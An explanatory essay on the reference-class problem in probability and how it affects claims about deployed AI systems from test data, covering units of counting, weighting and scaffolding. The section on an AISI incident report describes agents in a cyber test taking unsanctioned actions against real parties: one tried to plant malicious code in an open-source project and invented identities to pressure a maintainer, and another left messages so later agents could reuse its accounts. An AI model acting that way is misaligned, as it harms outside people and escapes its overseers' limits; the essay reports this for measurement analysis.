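# The reference-class problem in inferring what deployed AI systems are like from non-random samples

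## What a reference class is, and why the choice of one matters

A reference class is the set of cases from which someone takes a frequency to assign a probability to a single case or a wider group of cases. An actuary pricing life insurance for a fifty-year-old man looks up the death rate among fifty-year-old men, who are the reference class. The reference-class problem is the difficulty of choosing that set, because every case belongs to many sets with different frequencies. Philosophers of probability have argued about it since the nineteenth century. It now comes up whenever people say what AI systems in everyday use are like, since most of their evidence comes from other sources: tests, training runs, donated chats and incident reports.

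Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the model misbehaves in 40 of them, or 4%. How often will it misbehave once people are using it? The quick answer is 4% again, and it rests on a form of argument that logicians call the statistical syllogism:

- A share p of the Fs are G.
- This is an F.
- So the chance that this is G is p.

F stands for the reference class and G for the attribute of interest, here misbehaviour. The problem is in the second line. The developer measured p among tests, and a customer's conversation next month is not a test. For the argument to apply to that conversation, the developer has to widen F to something like "conversations with this model, whether or not they are tests", and nobody has measured p for that class.

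Even among the tests, p depends on which ones are counted. Suppose the developer sorts the same 1,000 tests by whether the model could use software tools (run code, send an email) and by whether the tester was pushing it to break a rule. The counts below are invented.

| Class of tests | Tests | Misbehaved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Model had tools | 200 | 30 | 15% |
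| Tester pressed the model to break a rule | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Tester made an ordinary request | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Ordinary request, model had tools | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

Suppose a customer is about to make an ordinary request to the model with tools switched on. Even if we ignore that she is a customer and not a tester, her conversation fits four of the five rows. The syllogism therefore gives four different chances, from 0.6% to 15%, each based on a true premise. The form of the argument gives us no reason to choose one over the others.

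### Populations, samples and exchangeability

The target population is all the cases a claim is about, for example every conversation a model will have in its first month of release. The unit is the thing counted, which could be a model, a running copy of it, a conversation, a single action or a user. The sample is the set of cases someone examined, and the selection process is whatever determined which cases entered the sample.

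In a probability sample, every case in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. If an engineer numbers last month's conversations and has a random-number generator pick 1,000 of them, those 1,000 are a probability sample of last month's conversations. They are a non-random sample of next month's, because no conversation from next month could have been picked.

The syllogism requires a sample whose cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable, for a given person, if shuffling them would not change the probabilities that person gives to the pattern of results. With two cases, this means that "the first misbehaves and the second does not" is exactly as probable as "the second misbehaves and the first does not". The results need not be independent. Someone drawing balls from a bag with an unknown mix of red and white should expect more red after seeing several reds, but has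 no reason to think red-then-white more likely than white-then-red. Learning from a sample is possible because early draws carry information about later ones and no draw has a special position.

If tested and future conversations are exchangeable, a large batch of tests is a good guide to the future and 4% is a sensible estimate. A random draw that gives every case an equal chance ensures exchangeability. Without such a draw, someone has to argue for it, and in the example the argument looks weak because testers pressed the model to break a rule in 30% of the tests, and customers will presumably do so much less often.

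### Bayes' theorem

The rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence is Bayes' theorem. It follows from the usual definition of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives as a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. The definition lets one write P(H and E) in two ways, as P(H | E) × P(E) and as P(E | H) × P(H). Setting them equal and dividing by P(E) gives the theorem:

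P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the revised probability.

Suppose 4% of conversations involve misbehaviour, and an automatic filter flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 conversations, 40 involve misbehaviour, and the filter flags 36 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 harmless ones, for a total of 84. The probability that a flagged conversation involves misbehaviour is therefore 36/84, or about 43%.

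Working in odds is often quicker. The prior odds are 4 to 96. A flag is 18 times as likely for a bad conversation as for a harmless one (90% against 5%), so the posterior odds are 72 to 96, or 3 to 4, which is again a probability of 43%.

Now suppose the analyst takes the prior from a different class of conversations, and it is 1%. The odds become 18 to 99, and the posterior falls to about 15%. The filter is unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the class used to set the prior. Using Bayesian methods therefore does not by itself solve the reference-class problem.

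### Venn's consumptive and Reichenbach's rule

The Cambridge logician John Venn gave the problem its first full treatment in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He held that probability is about series, his term for long runs of cases that are irregular individually but regular in aggregate. He asked how to find the right series for a given man, John Smith, who has an indefinite number of attributes, each of which puts him in a different class. Using figures he said were imaginary, Venn supposed that 99 in 100 men aged thirty survive another year, as do 19 in 20 paupers of that age but only one in three consumptives (people with tuberculosis). A man of thirty who is both a pauper and consumptive therefore has a survival chance of 99%, 95% or 33%, depending on which class is used.

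Venn pointed out that ordinary logic doesn't have this difficulty. If no consumptive lives to forty, then this consumptive will not, and no other true generalisation about paupers or Englishmen can contradict that conclusion. But Venn's three survival rates can all be true and still imply three different probabilities of survival for the same man.

Venn thought the difficulty was mild when the classes are nested, as when Smith is an animal, a man, an Englishman and a Suffolk farmer. Too wide a class makes the estimate wrong more often and by more, while too narrow a class has too few members to give a stable frequency. Venn advised using the class that shares as many attributes with the individual as possible while remaining large enough. People estimating how long someone will live rarely notice that they are choosing a class, because "men of this age in this country" seems obvious. They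 do notice when estimating the risk of a house fire, since a house can be wooden, or have stoves, or both, and insurance offices drew rough lines between ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous risks. Conversations with a language model are more like houses than people in this respect, because nobody has a settled list of their kinds.

The problem is worse when classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten consumptives. These two rates don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go. If 100 of 1,000 English residents do well, 100 of 1,000 consumptive residents do badly, and 50 people belong to both groups, all 50 could be among the English who do well or among the consumptives who do badly. The share of consumptive English people who do well could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. In practice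 most people would go by the illness and ignore the nationality. Venn agreed that this was sensible, but he observed that it relies on knowledge beyond the two rates.

Venn concluded that the statistics describe the series and permit no inference at all about John Smith as an individual. An insurance office can still use them, because it sells many policies and either average will balance its books in the long run if the mix of customers stays the same. They are much less useful to Smith, who is deciding whether to board the ship. Similarly, a developer whose AI system handles millions of conversations is in roughly the office's position, while a doctor about to give that system one patient's record is closer to Smith's.

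Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century German philosopher who named the problem, gave much the same advice as Venn, which was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule balances how closely the class fits the individual case against how many cases it contains. Thorn (2019) reports in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that a version of the rule is still widely held. Thorn's paper addresses the Madeira situation, where good statistics exist for two relevant classes but there are none for the cases that fall in both.

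### Hájek's argument that every useful view of probability has the problem

Venn and Reichenbach were frequentists, who took a probability to be a frequency in a class or series of cases. Frequentists can't avoid the reference-class problem, because a frequency is only defined relative to a class. Many philosophers have treated the problem as a fatal objection to frequentism in particular, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of its four main rivals have reference-class problems of their own.

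On the classical view, which goes back to Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how the cases are listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin, where heads and tails seem to be the only possibilities, but the coin could also land on its edge. Similarly, if we know nothing about a model, its probability of misbehaving is one in two if the cases are "misbehaves" and "behaves", but two in three if they are "lies", "oversteps its permissions" and "behaves".

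The logical view, associated with Rudolf Carnap, treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. On this view, the problem of choosing a class becomes one of choosing which evidence to use, since "he is English" and "he is consumptive" support the same hypothesis to different degrees. Carnap's answer was to use the total evidence, meaning everything one knows.

On the propensity view, a probability is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. But a single trial is an instance of many set-ups, and the tendency may differ for each. For example, one conversation can be a run of a model, a run of that model under a particular company's instructions, and a run under those instructions with tools switched on.

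That leaves subjectivism, which takes probabilities to be a person's degrees of belief. If those beliefs only have to satisfy the axioms of probability, there is no reference-class problem, because nothing requires them to match the frequency in any particular class. A person may start at 4% or at 90%. Most people want more than this from a probability, and the obvious addition is that beliefs should follow known frequencies, but then the believer has to know which frequencies to follow.

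Hájek granted that some versions of these views avoid the reference-class problem entirely, as the most permissive subjectivism does. He called them "no-theory" theories, and they avoid the problem by constraining probabilities so little that it is unclear why anyone should be guided by those probabilities. On his account, any view of probability informative enough to be useful has the problem. His argument seems right at least for the uses that matter here, because anyone who wants to learn about deployment from test results has already accepted that the results should constrain the estimate.

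Hájek's positive proposal separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event *is* when it appears to have different values as a member of different classes. The epistemological problem is which of those values a person ought to believe and act on. Hájek thought he could dissolve the metaphysical problem by treating conditional probability as basic. Textbooks start with plain probabilities and define conditional ones by the ratio given above. Hájek reversed this order, so that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi among those who had already built axioms on conditional probability directly.) On Hájek's view, the customer's conversation has no single probability of going wrong. It has one probability given that the model has tools and another given that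 the request is ordinary. These don't conflict, just as a town can be ten miles from one village and forty miles from another.

This removes the apparent paradox but does not help much with a decision. Suppose the developer switches tools on only where the chance of misbehaviour is below 2% per conversation. For the customer's request, the table gives two probabilities above that limit, 15% and 4%, and two below it, 1.7% and 0.6%. Even if all four are accurate conditional probabilities, the developer has to act on one of them. Hájek conceded that the epistemological problem remains.

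Carnap's advice to use all the evidence is a natural reply and hard to fault as an ideal, but a conversation described in every known detail usually matches no earlier one, so there is no frequency to look up. We have to leave out the details that make no difference, and choosing them may be circular. Hájek (2023) remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without an appeal to probabilities, which the class was supposed to supply.

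Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, distinguish finding one individual's probability from making predictions about many individuals at once. They argue that purely statistical tools cannot solve the reference-class problem for one person but can efficiently reduce it across many predictions. This is encouraging for Venn's insurance office, and for a developer who wants to know a rate over millions of conversations. But the tools learn from data, and before release the developer has no data from deployment.

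### Relevance and representation

The customer's case combines two questions that are better kept separate. The first, relevance, is which class of cases bears on the claim. The second, representation, is whether the examined cases resemble the rest of that class.

An American drug case shows the difference between relevance and representation. Officers arrested Charles Shonubi at JFK airport in December 1991, and a court convicted him of importing heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when nobody caught him. To estimate that amount, the prosecution at one stage offered figures for the heroin found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first trip and his last. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since about whether that was the right class, which is a dispute about relevance. Even if it was, the figures came only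 from smugglers who got caught. If heavy loads are easier to detect than light ones, those people carried more than smugglers usually do, and the sample would be unrepresentative whichever nationality or airport defined the class.

Venn describes the same problem in his Madeira example. The insurance office's tables hold for people who come to it "at random, or in their fair proportions". Once consumptives learn that they can get better terms by announcing their illness, they will announce it. The mix of people insured simply as English will then change, and the old rate for the English will be wrong even though the class is still defined the same way.

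In the developer's case, "ordinary requests to the model with tools" may well be the relevant class for the customer. The table has 60 tests in it. If the developer built those tests from tasks on which an earlier model had failed, they are harder than ordinary requests usually are, and 1.7% is probably too high. If it built them from tasks that were easy to score automatically, 1.7% could be too high or too low. A random sample of last month's conversations would remove the selection problem for last month, but it wouldn't establish whether last month's users are the right class for a hospital that signs up tomorrow. Under the self-sampling assumption in anthropic reasoning, a person reasons as if he were a random draw from all observers in his reference class. There, the class is in dispute and there is no known selection process to inspect.

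The separation is not perfect, because the evidence about relevance usually comes from the same sample. The developer believes that tools matter because the model misbehaved in 15% of the tests with tools and in 1.25% of those without. But part of that difference comes from how the testers chose their cases. They pressed the model to break a rule in 140 of the 200 tests with tools, and in only 160 of the 800 without. Among ordinary requests, the model misbehaved in 1 of 60 tests with tools and 3 of 640 without, and a single case is weak evidence that tools matter.

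## Stating which AI systems the claim is about and what is being counted

Whether those 60 tests bear on the customer's request depends on what the developer wants to claim. "The model misbehaves 4% of the time" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which conversations it covers, over what period, or what is being counted. A claim that could later be found true or false is that, of the conversations business customers hold with this version of the model in November, with tools on and the standard filters running, 4% will contain at least one action the customer had forbidden. This claim specifies a population (business customers' conversations), a unit (the conversation), a period (November), conditions (the version, the tools and the filters) and a definition of misbehaviour.

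The developer should write all this down before computing anything. The same data can yield several accurate rates, as the 1,000 tests did, so someone who chooses among them afterwards can pick the one she likes. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that AI evaluators learn from social scientists, who have long measured disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Before counting it in a system's output, evaluators have to choose the groups, decide which patterns count (comparing a group to animals, for instance), specify the population of outputs and set a rule for sampling from it. They also have to recheck that a measure is valid whenever they use it in a new context.

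Reporting a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, also involves choosing what to count. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. In Executive Gov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and asking the questions again would add no information. But if the 100 questions were drawn at random from a large pool, its accuracy on the pool is uncertain. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. NIST notes that evaluators who report a plain average may not make clear which accuracy they mean.

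### Choosing the unit

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and an agent run is its work on one task from start to finish. Suppose a company sells a chat product and an agent product, and counts each chat and each run as one conversation. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Conversations | Actions | Bad actions | Conversations with a bad action | Share of actions |
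|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 900 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 1% |
| Agent runs | 100 | 20,000 | 30 | 30% | 0.15% |
| Both | 1,000 | 20,900 | 39 | 3.9% | 0.19% |

Each chat has one action and each agent run has 200, with at most one bad action per run. The company can truthfully report a rate of 3.9% per conversation, 0.19% per action or 30% per agent run. Weighting its two products equally gives 15.5%. The ranking of the products also depends on the unit. The agent's rate is 30 times the chatbot's per conversation, but the chatbot's rate is nearly seven times the agent's per action.

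The right unit depends on the decision. A customer about to hand the agent a task needs the 30% figure. An engineer building a filter that checks every action before it takes effect needs the 0.19% figure. From it, she can work out that a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 209 false alarms for at most 39 real ones. A manager planning for next week's complaints can multiply 3.9% by the expected number of conversations, provided the mix of chats and runs stays the same. The 15.5% figure would apply if agent runs grew to half of all conversations, which would raise the overall rate even if neither product changed.

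For decisions about people, the unit to count should be the user. The 39 bad conversations could have come from 39 customers or from three, and the company needs to know which before it decides how many to notify.

The running copy is the relevant unit for containment, because a security team has to know how many copies to watch and whether trouble in one makes trouble in another more likely. A company usually runs many copies of a model at once, each with its own instructions and history. The number of copies differs from the number of conversations when an agent starts several copies to split a task.

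Some decisions, such as whether to release a model, apply to every copy of it. For these decisions, and for claims like "most current models will do this", the unit to count is the model. Tests of seven models therefore give a sample of seven, no matter how many times the testers ran each one.

One rate can't always be converted into another. Thirty bad actions in 100 agent runs could affect 30 runs, as in the table, or all occur in one run, for a rate per run of 1%. If each of the 200 actions in a run independently had a 0.15% chance of going wrong, we would expect 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^200, or about 26%, of runs to be affected. Someone who has only the rate per action needs to find out how the failures cluster to calculate the rate per run.

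Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this difficulty with its own customers. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a piece of software). Anthropic counted calls because it had no reliable way to group the requests from its customers' programs into sessions. Using Claude to classify the calls, it estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every run had 200 calls, that figure would be compatible with irreversible actions in anything from 0.8% of runs to all of them. Anthropic also points out that sampling by call over-represents deployments that make many calls. In the table above, for example, agent runs make up 10% of conversations but 96% of actions. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding product, but people use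 that product overwhelmingly for software work.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts the same phenomena by user and by message. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user figures are higher because one such message is enough to count a user, even if the user's other messages that week are unrelated. The number that matters for planning clinical help is the number of users, which at 0.07% is 700 per million weekly users. The figures also depend on the period, since someone who has a crisis once a month appears in one weekly count out of four but in every monthly count.

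OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because they differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

### Doing nothing, and doing serious harm

A rate also depends on how the analyst counts cases where the system failed to do anything useful. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which studies agents that operate phones, sorts safety-critical moments into safe actions, unsafe actions and no useful action. Evaluators who report only the share of moments without harm count the third outcome as safe. The paper therefore also reports conditional safety, which is the number of safe actions divided by the total number of safe and unsafe actions.

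Suppose one agent acts safely in 60 of 100 such moments, unsafely in 20 and uselessly in 20, while a clumsier agent acts safely in 10, unsafely in 10 and uselessly in 80. The clumsier agent is harmless more often (90% of moments against 80%), but its conditional safety, which excludes the useless actions, is lower (50% against 75%). Someone choosing between the agents as they are now might reasonably care about total harm, which is lower for the clumsier one. But someone predicting how the clumsier agent will behave once its maker has improved its skills should worry about its 50% conditional safety.

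A simple count of violations also leaves out severity. An agent that deletes a database by mistake and an agent that sorts a list wrongly each add one violation to the count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on almost any average.

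### Model, scaffolding and context

People often leave the conditions out of a claim by naming only the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, explain what goes wrong with a short formula:

B = f(M, S, C).

B is the behaviour of the deployed system. M is the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. S is the scaffolding, meaning everything the product puts around the model, such as its instructions, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, including the users, the kind of task and human oversight. Two medical products could run identical weights but behave differently. One might pass a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and return the answer, while the other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends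 anything. No test of the weights alone can give the right answer for both products, so M does not identify B in the statistical sense.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then looked at what existing benchmarks measure. Two outside coders scored eleven of them on eight features of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured), and later did the same for five more. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.87. None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a system helps its user check an answer. Only τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents under company-style policies, scored above 0 on whether the user can steer how the model works, and it scored 1. WildBench is drawn from more than a million logs of real chats, but it grades single responses against a checklist and still scored 0 on six of the eight features.

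An audit like this can't show that the missing features affect behaviour, so the study also included an experiment. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two raters scored them without knowing which instructions the model had received. Twelve of the questions left out information the model needed. For those, the table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer.

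| Instructions to the model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user verify the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A buyer who chose a model by its plain-chatbot score would pick Llama. If she then added the verification instructions, her product would score 0.50, whereas Claude would have scored 2.00. Each score comes from only twelve transcripts, so the details deserve caution, and Llama's differences are not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.063). The experiment also varied only the instructions and had no real users, and the raters scored three of the eight features.

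Vishwarupe and colleagues say that testing M cannot identify B unless S and C are fixed or assumed irrelevant. A developer can fix S by testing the finished product, with its instructions and tools in place, and limiting the claim to that product. She can also assume that S makes no difference to the behaviour in question and check this by varying S. In the experiment, that assumption would have held for GPT-4o, whose plain-chatbot score matches its other three exactly, but failed for Claude. Under the formula, then, inferring deployed behaviour from a test requires assumptions, which other people can examine if they are stated. C is harder to deal with than S, because nobody can fix before release who the users will be.

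They also go too far in proposing that evidence from one level, such as responses to fixed questions, gives an upper bound on how aligned a system is at a higher level, such as deployment. Nothing in the formula implies that systems behave worse in deployment than in the test. Scaffolding can improve behaviour, as it did when Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00.

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies can observe B directly once a product is out. They reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, but not whether a user could check what it told her. That is true of those metrics, but usage data can cover more. Anthropic's count of irreversible actions and OpenAI's count of users in distress both come from usage. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a modest request. They want "model M is aligned" to become "model M under scaffold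 S in context C scores X on dimensions D", with "not measured" as an acceptable entry wherever it is true.

### Equal weight per task, or weight by use

Even after the unit is settled, an average depends on how the units are weighted. Economists and AI researchers call a system's ability "jagged" when the system does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge with repeating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans sag more. Weighting each span equally gives an average length of 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so weighting by distance gives an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

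In Gans's full model, tasks lie along a line and the AI knows the right answers at randomly scattered points, with λ points per unit of length on average. Between those points it has to interpolate, and its expected squared error is one sixth of the length of the gap it is in. The average gap has length 1/λ. But a task that falls at random on the line is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, in proportion to length. Writing X for the length of a gap, the average gap around a task is

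E[X²] / E[X] = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ,

which is twice the average gap. The expected error doubles too, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Making the AI better by adding known points shrinks every gap but leaves the ratio at 2. On the bridge, spans of 1 and 4 metres would still put the walker on long spans for 80% of the way.

The factor of 2 depends on the assumption that tasks fall evenly along the line. Real users may mostly bring common tasks, and if those are also common in the training data, use will concentrate where the AI is reliable. A walker who spent 80% of her time on the short spans would experience an average of 3.2 metres, better than the engineer's 5. Gans also considers users who can see the gaps and avoid the long ones. Weighting by use can therefore make a system look worse or better than weighting tasks equally, and finding out which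 requires data on use. In the company example, the system looks better, with 3.9% when weighted by use and 15.5% with equal weights.

Weighting every kind of task equally suits a developer who wants to know how many kinds still need work. The weights should instead reflect how often each kind of task comes up in use if the goal is to predict how often people will encounter a failure. A developer who knows those frequencies can adjust test results to match them by giving each case an importance weight, which is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

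### What 10 of 122 runs describe

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before they reach the public. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge set in simulated networks. In 10 of them (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

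AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

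The 8.2% also depends on which models AISI ran most often. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Since Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's. The rates are therefore 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43), 3% for Sol (1 of 35) and zero for the other five models together (0 of 44). Weighting all seven models equally lowers the average to 3.4%. Counted by model, 2 of 7 took an unsanctioned action at least once.

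The runs were also not independent of each other. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions and traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The order of the runs therefore mattered, and treating them as 122 independent trials would make the 8.2% look more precise than it is.

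The 8.2% figure applies to those 122 runs, with that mix of models, in that set-up, in July 2026, and it is accurate only if AISI's reviewers found every case. The most similar wider population is AISI's future cyber tests, and the figure is a good reason to restrict internet access in them, as AISI is now doing. It is a poor estimate of how often the behaviour occurs when members of the public use the same models with the filters on. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test (evaluation awareness). One clear case is enough to show that something is possible, so the report does establish that agents can do this without anyone telling them to.

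### Signs of a badly stated claim

The most obvious sign is a missing denominator. "AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions" would be alarming if the actions came from 20 runs and much less so if they came from 20 million. A subtler mistake is to divide a count of one thing by a count of another. Nineteen actions over 122 runs comes to 15.6%, but that isn't the share of runs with an unsanctioned action, because several of the actions happened in the same run.

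Another sign is a relative change reported without the underlying rates. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in recent traffic, but did not give the rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% are both 65% cuts, but they would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers.

Claims about users also deserve suspicion when they are drawn from test results. OpenAI's automated graders rated the updated GPT-5 compliant with the company's standards 92% of the time on more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were highly likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The result therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 8% of people in distress.

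Finally, some claims identify the system only by the model's name. "Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in 21% of runs" has a number, a unit and a denominator, but a reader would naturally apply it to the product she can buy. The accurate claim is that Mythos 5 took at least one unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of one cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with internet access on and the developer's cyber filters off.

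## Deciding how narrow the class should be

An analyst who has written down the population, the unit and the conditions must still choose which past cases to use for the rate. Suppose a company wants to know how often its agent fails when the agent has a payment tool. The company has records of 1,000 agent runs, and 20 of them failed, or 2%. Only 20 of the runs had a payment tool, and 3 of those failed, or 15%. (The figures for this company are hypothetical throughout.) Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but he didn't specify what makes statistics reliable.

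### What a narrow class gains and loses

Scoring forecasts by their squared error puts narrowness and reliability on one scale. Suppose a class of runs has a true failure rate p, and someone forecasts v for every run in it. Each failed run adds (1 − v)² to the error and each successful run adds v², so the average is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = p(1 − p) + (v − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero only when v equals p, so using a wider class's rate instead adds the squared difference between the two rates. Someone who knew every rate exactly should therefore use the narrowest class she can recognise. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves this for every proper scoring rule, that is, any rule under which people expect their best score from reporting what they believe. His proof compares only forecasters who give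 the same probability to cases they can't tell apart. Without that restriction, a forecaster who knew each outcome would score best.

If the company estimates p from n runs, the average squared error of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n. The narrow class does better on average when that error is smaller than the squared gap between the narrow and the wide rate. If payment runs really fail 10% of the time, against 2% for all runs, 15 payment runs are enough for the narrow class to do better. If they really fail 3% of the time, it takes about 290. The company doesn't know which case it is in, because the true rate is what it is trying to estimate.

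The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed splitting a class only by attributes that change the probability, and stopping when none are left. This limit on narrowing doesn't depend on the number of cases. Under his rule, the company should separate out payment runs if the tool matters, and ignore the day of the week if the day doesn't. This avoids wasting data, but the company still needs enough runs of each kind to find out which attributes matter.

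Without a limit, the preference for narrow classes leads to a class that contains only the case itself. The failure rate in that class is either 0 or 100%, and nobody knows which until the run is over. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, points out that a court once came close to using such a class. The first estimate of how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled multiplied the 427.7 grams he was carrying when caught by his eight trips, which gave 3.4 kilograms. The judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence".

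### When a subset overrides the larger class

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn states Reichenbach's preference as two principles. First, if someone knows that a case belongs to a class R and that a share u of R has some property, she has a reason to assign probability u to the case having that property, though other information can defeat that reason. Second, the reason is defeated if she knows that the case also belongs to a subset of R with a different rate. If 40% of dogs and 70% of dachshunds live to twelve, a dachshund called Flint has a 70% chance of doing so.

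The subset rule determines which failure rate to use for the customer who is about to make an ordinary request to a model with tools. The developer's tests had a failure rate of 4% overall, 15% with tools and 0.6% on ordinary requests. All three classes contain the 60 tests that combined an ordinary request with tools, so the rate in those 60, 1.7%, overrides the other three. But that rate comes from a single failure, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 8.9%.

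Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed a version of the rule that accounts for this imprecision by representing each rate as an interval, as Wallmann (2017) explains in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*. A subset overrides a larger class only if their intervals conflict, which means that neither lies inside the other. If the larger class's interval lies inside the subset's, the rule uses the larger class's rate. A class of one therefore never overrides a larger class, because its interval runs from 0 to 1 and contains every other interval.

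For the customer, Kyburg and Teng's rule gives a different answer from Thorn's two principles. The 60 tests still override the 15% figure for tests with tools, because that figure's interval (roughly 10% to 21%) conflicts with the interval for the 60 tests. They don't override the figure for ordinary requests, because its interval (about 0.2% to 1.5%) lies inside the interval for the 60 tests. The figure for ordinary requests in turn overrides the one for all tests, which leaves 0.6% as the best single figure.

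Wallmann objects that Kyburg and Teng's rule is unstable. Suppose the subset's rate is between 20% and 60%. If the larger class has a rate of 20%, the two don't conflict and the rule gives 20%, but if the larger class has a rate of 19%, they conflict and the rule gives "between 20% and 60%". The rule also ignores where in the interval the rate is likely to be. In an example Wallmann takes from M. Stone, 51% of the balls a company puts in its urns are red, but in its Taiwan division the share is between 1% and 52%. The rule gives a 51% chance of drawing red from a Taiwanese urn, so a gambler who follows it bets on red, even though nearly the whole range for Taiwan is below half.

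### Classes that overlap

The subset rule does not apply when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 2% of all the company's agent runs fail, compared with 10% of those that use a database and 8% of those in Portuguese. The company has no records of runs in Portuguese that used a database, and a customer is about to start one. Thorn's 2019 paper compares four approaches to such cases. The table applies them to the customer's run, where r and s are the two classes' failure rates and u is the overall rate.

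| Proposal | Rule | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | Draw no conclusion until there are data on the overlap | None |
| Kyburg and Teng | Somewhere between r and s | 8% to 10% |
| Thorn | rs / [rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)] | 1.0% |
| John Pollock | rs(1 − u) / [rs(1 − u) + u(1 − r)(1 − s)] | 32% |

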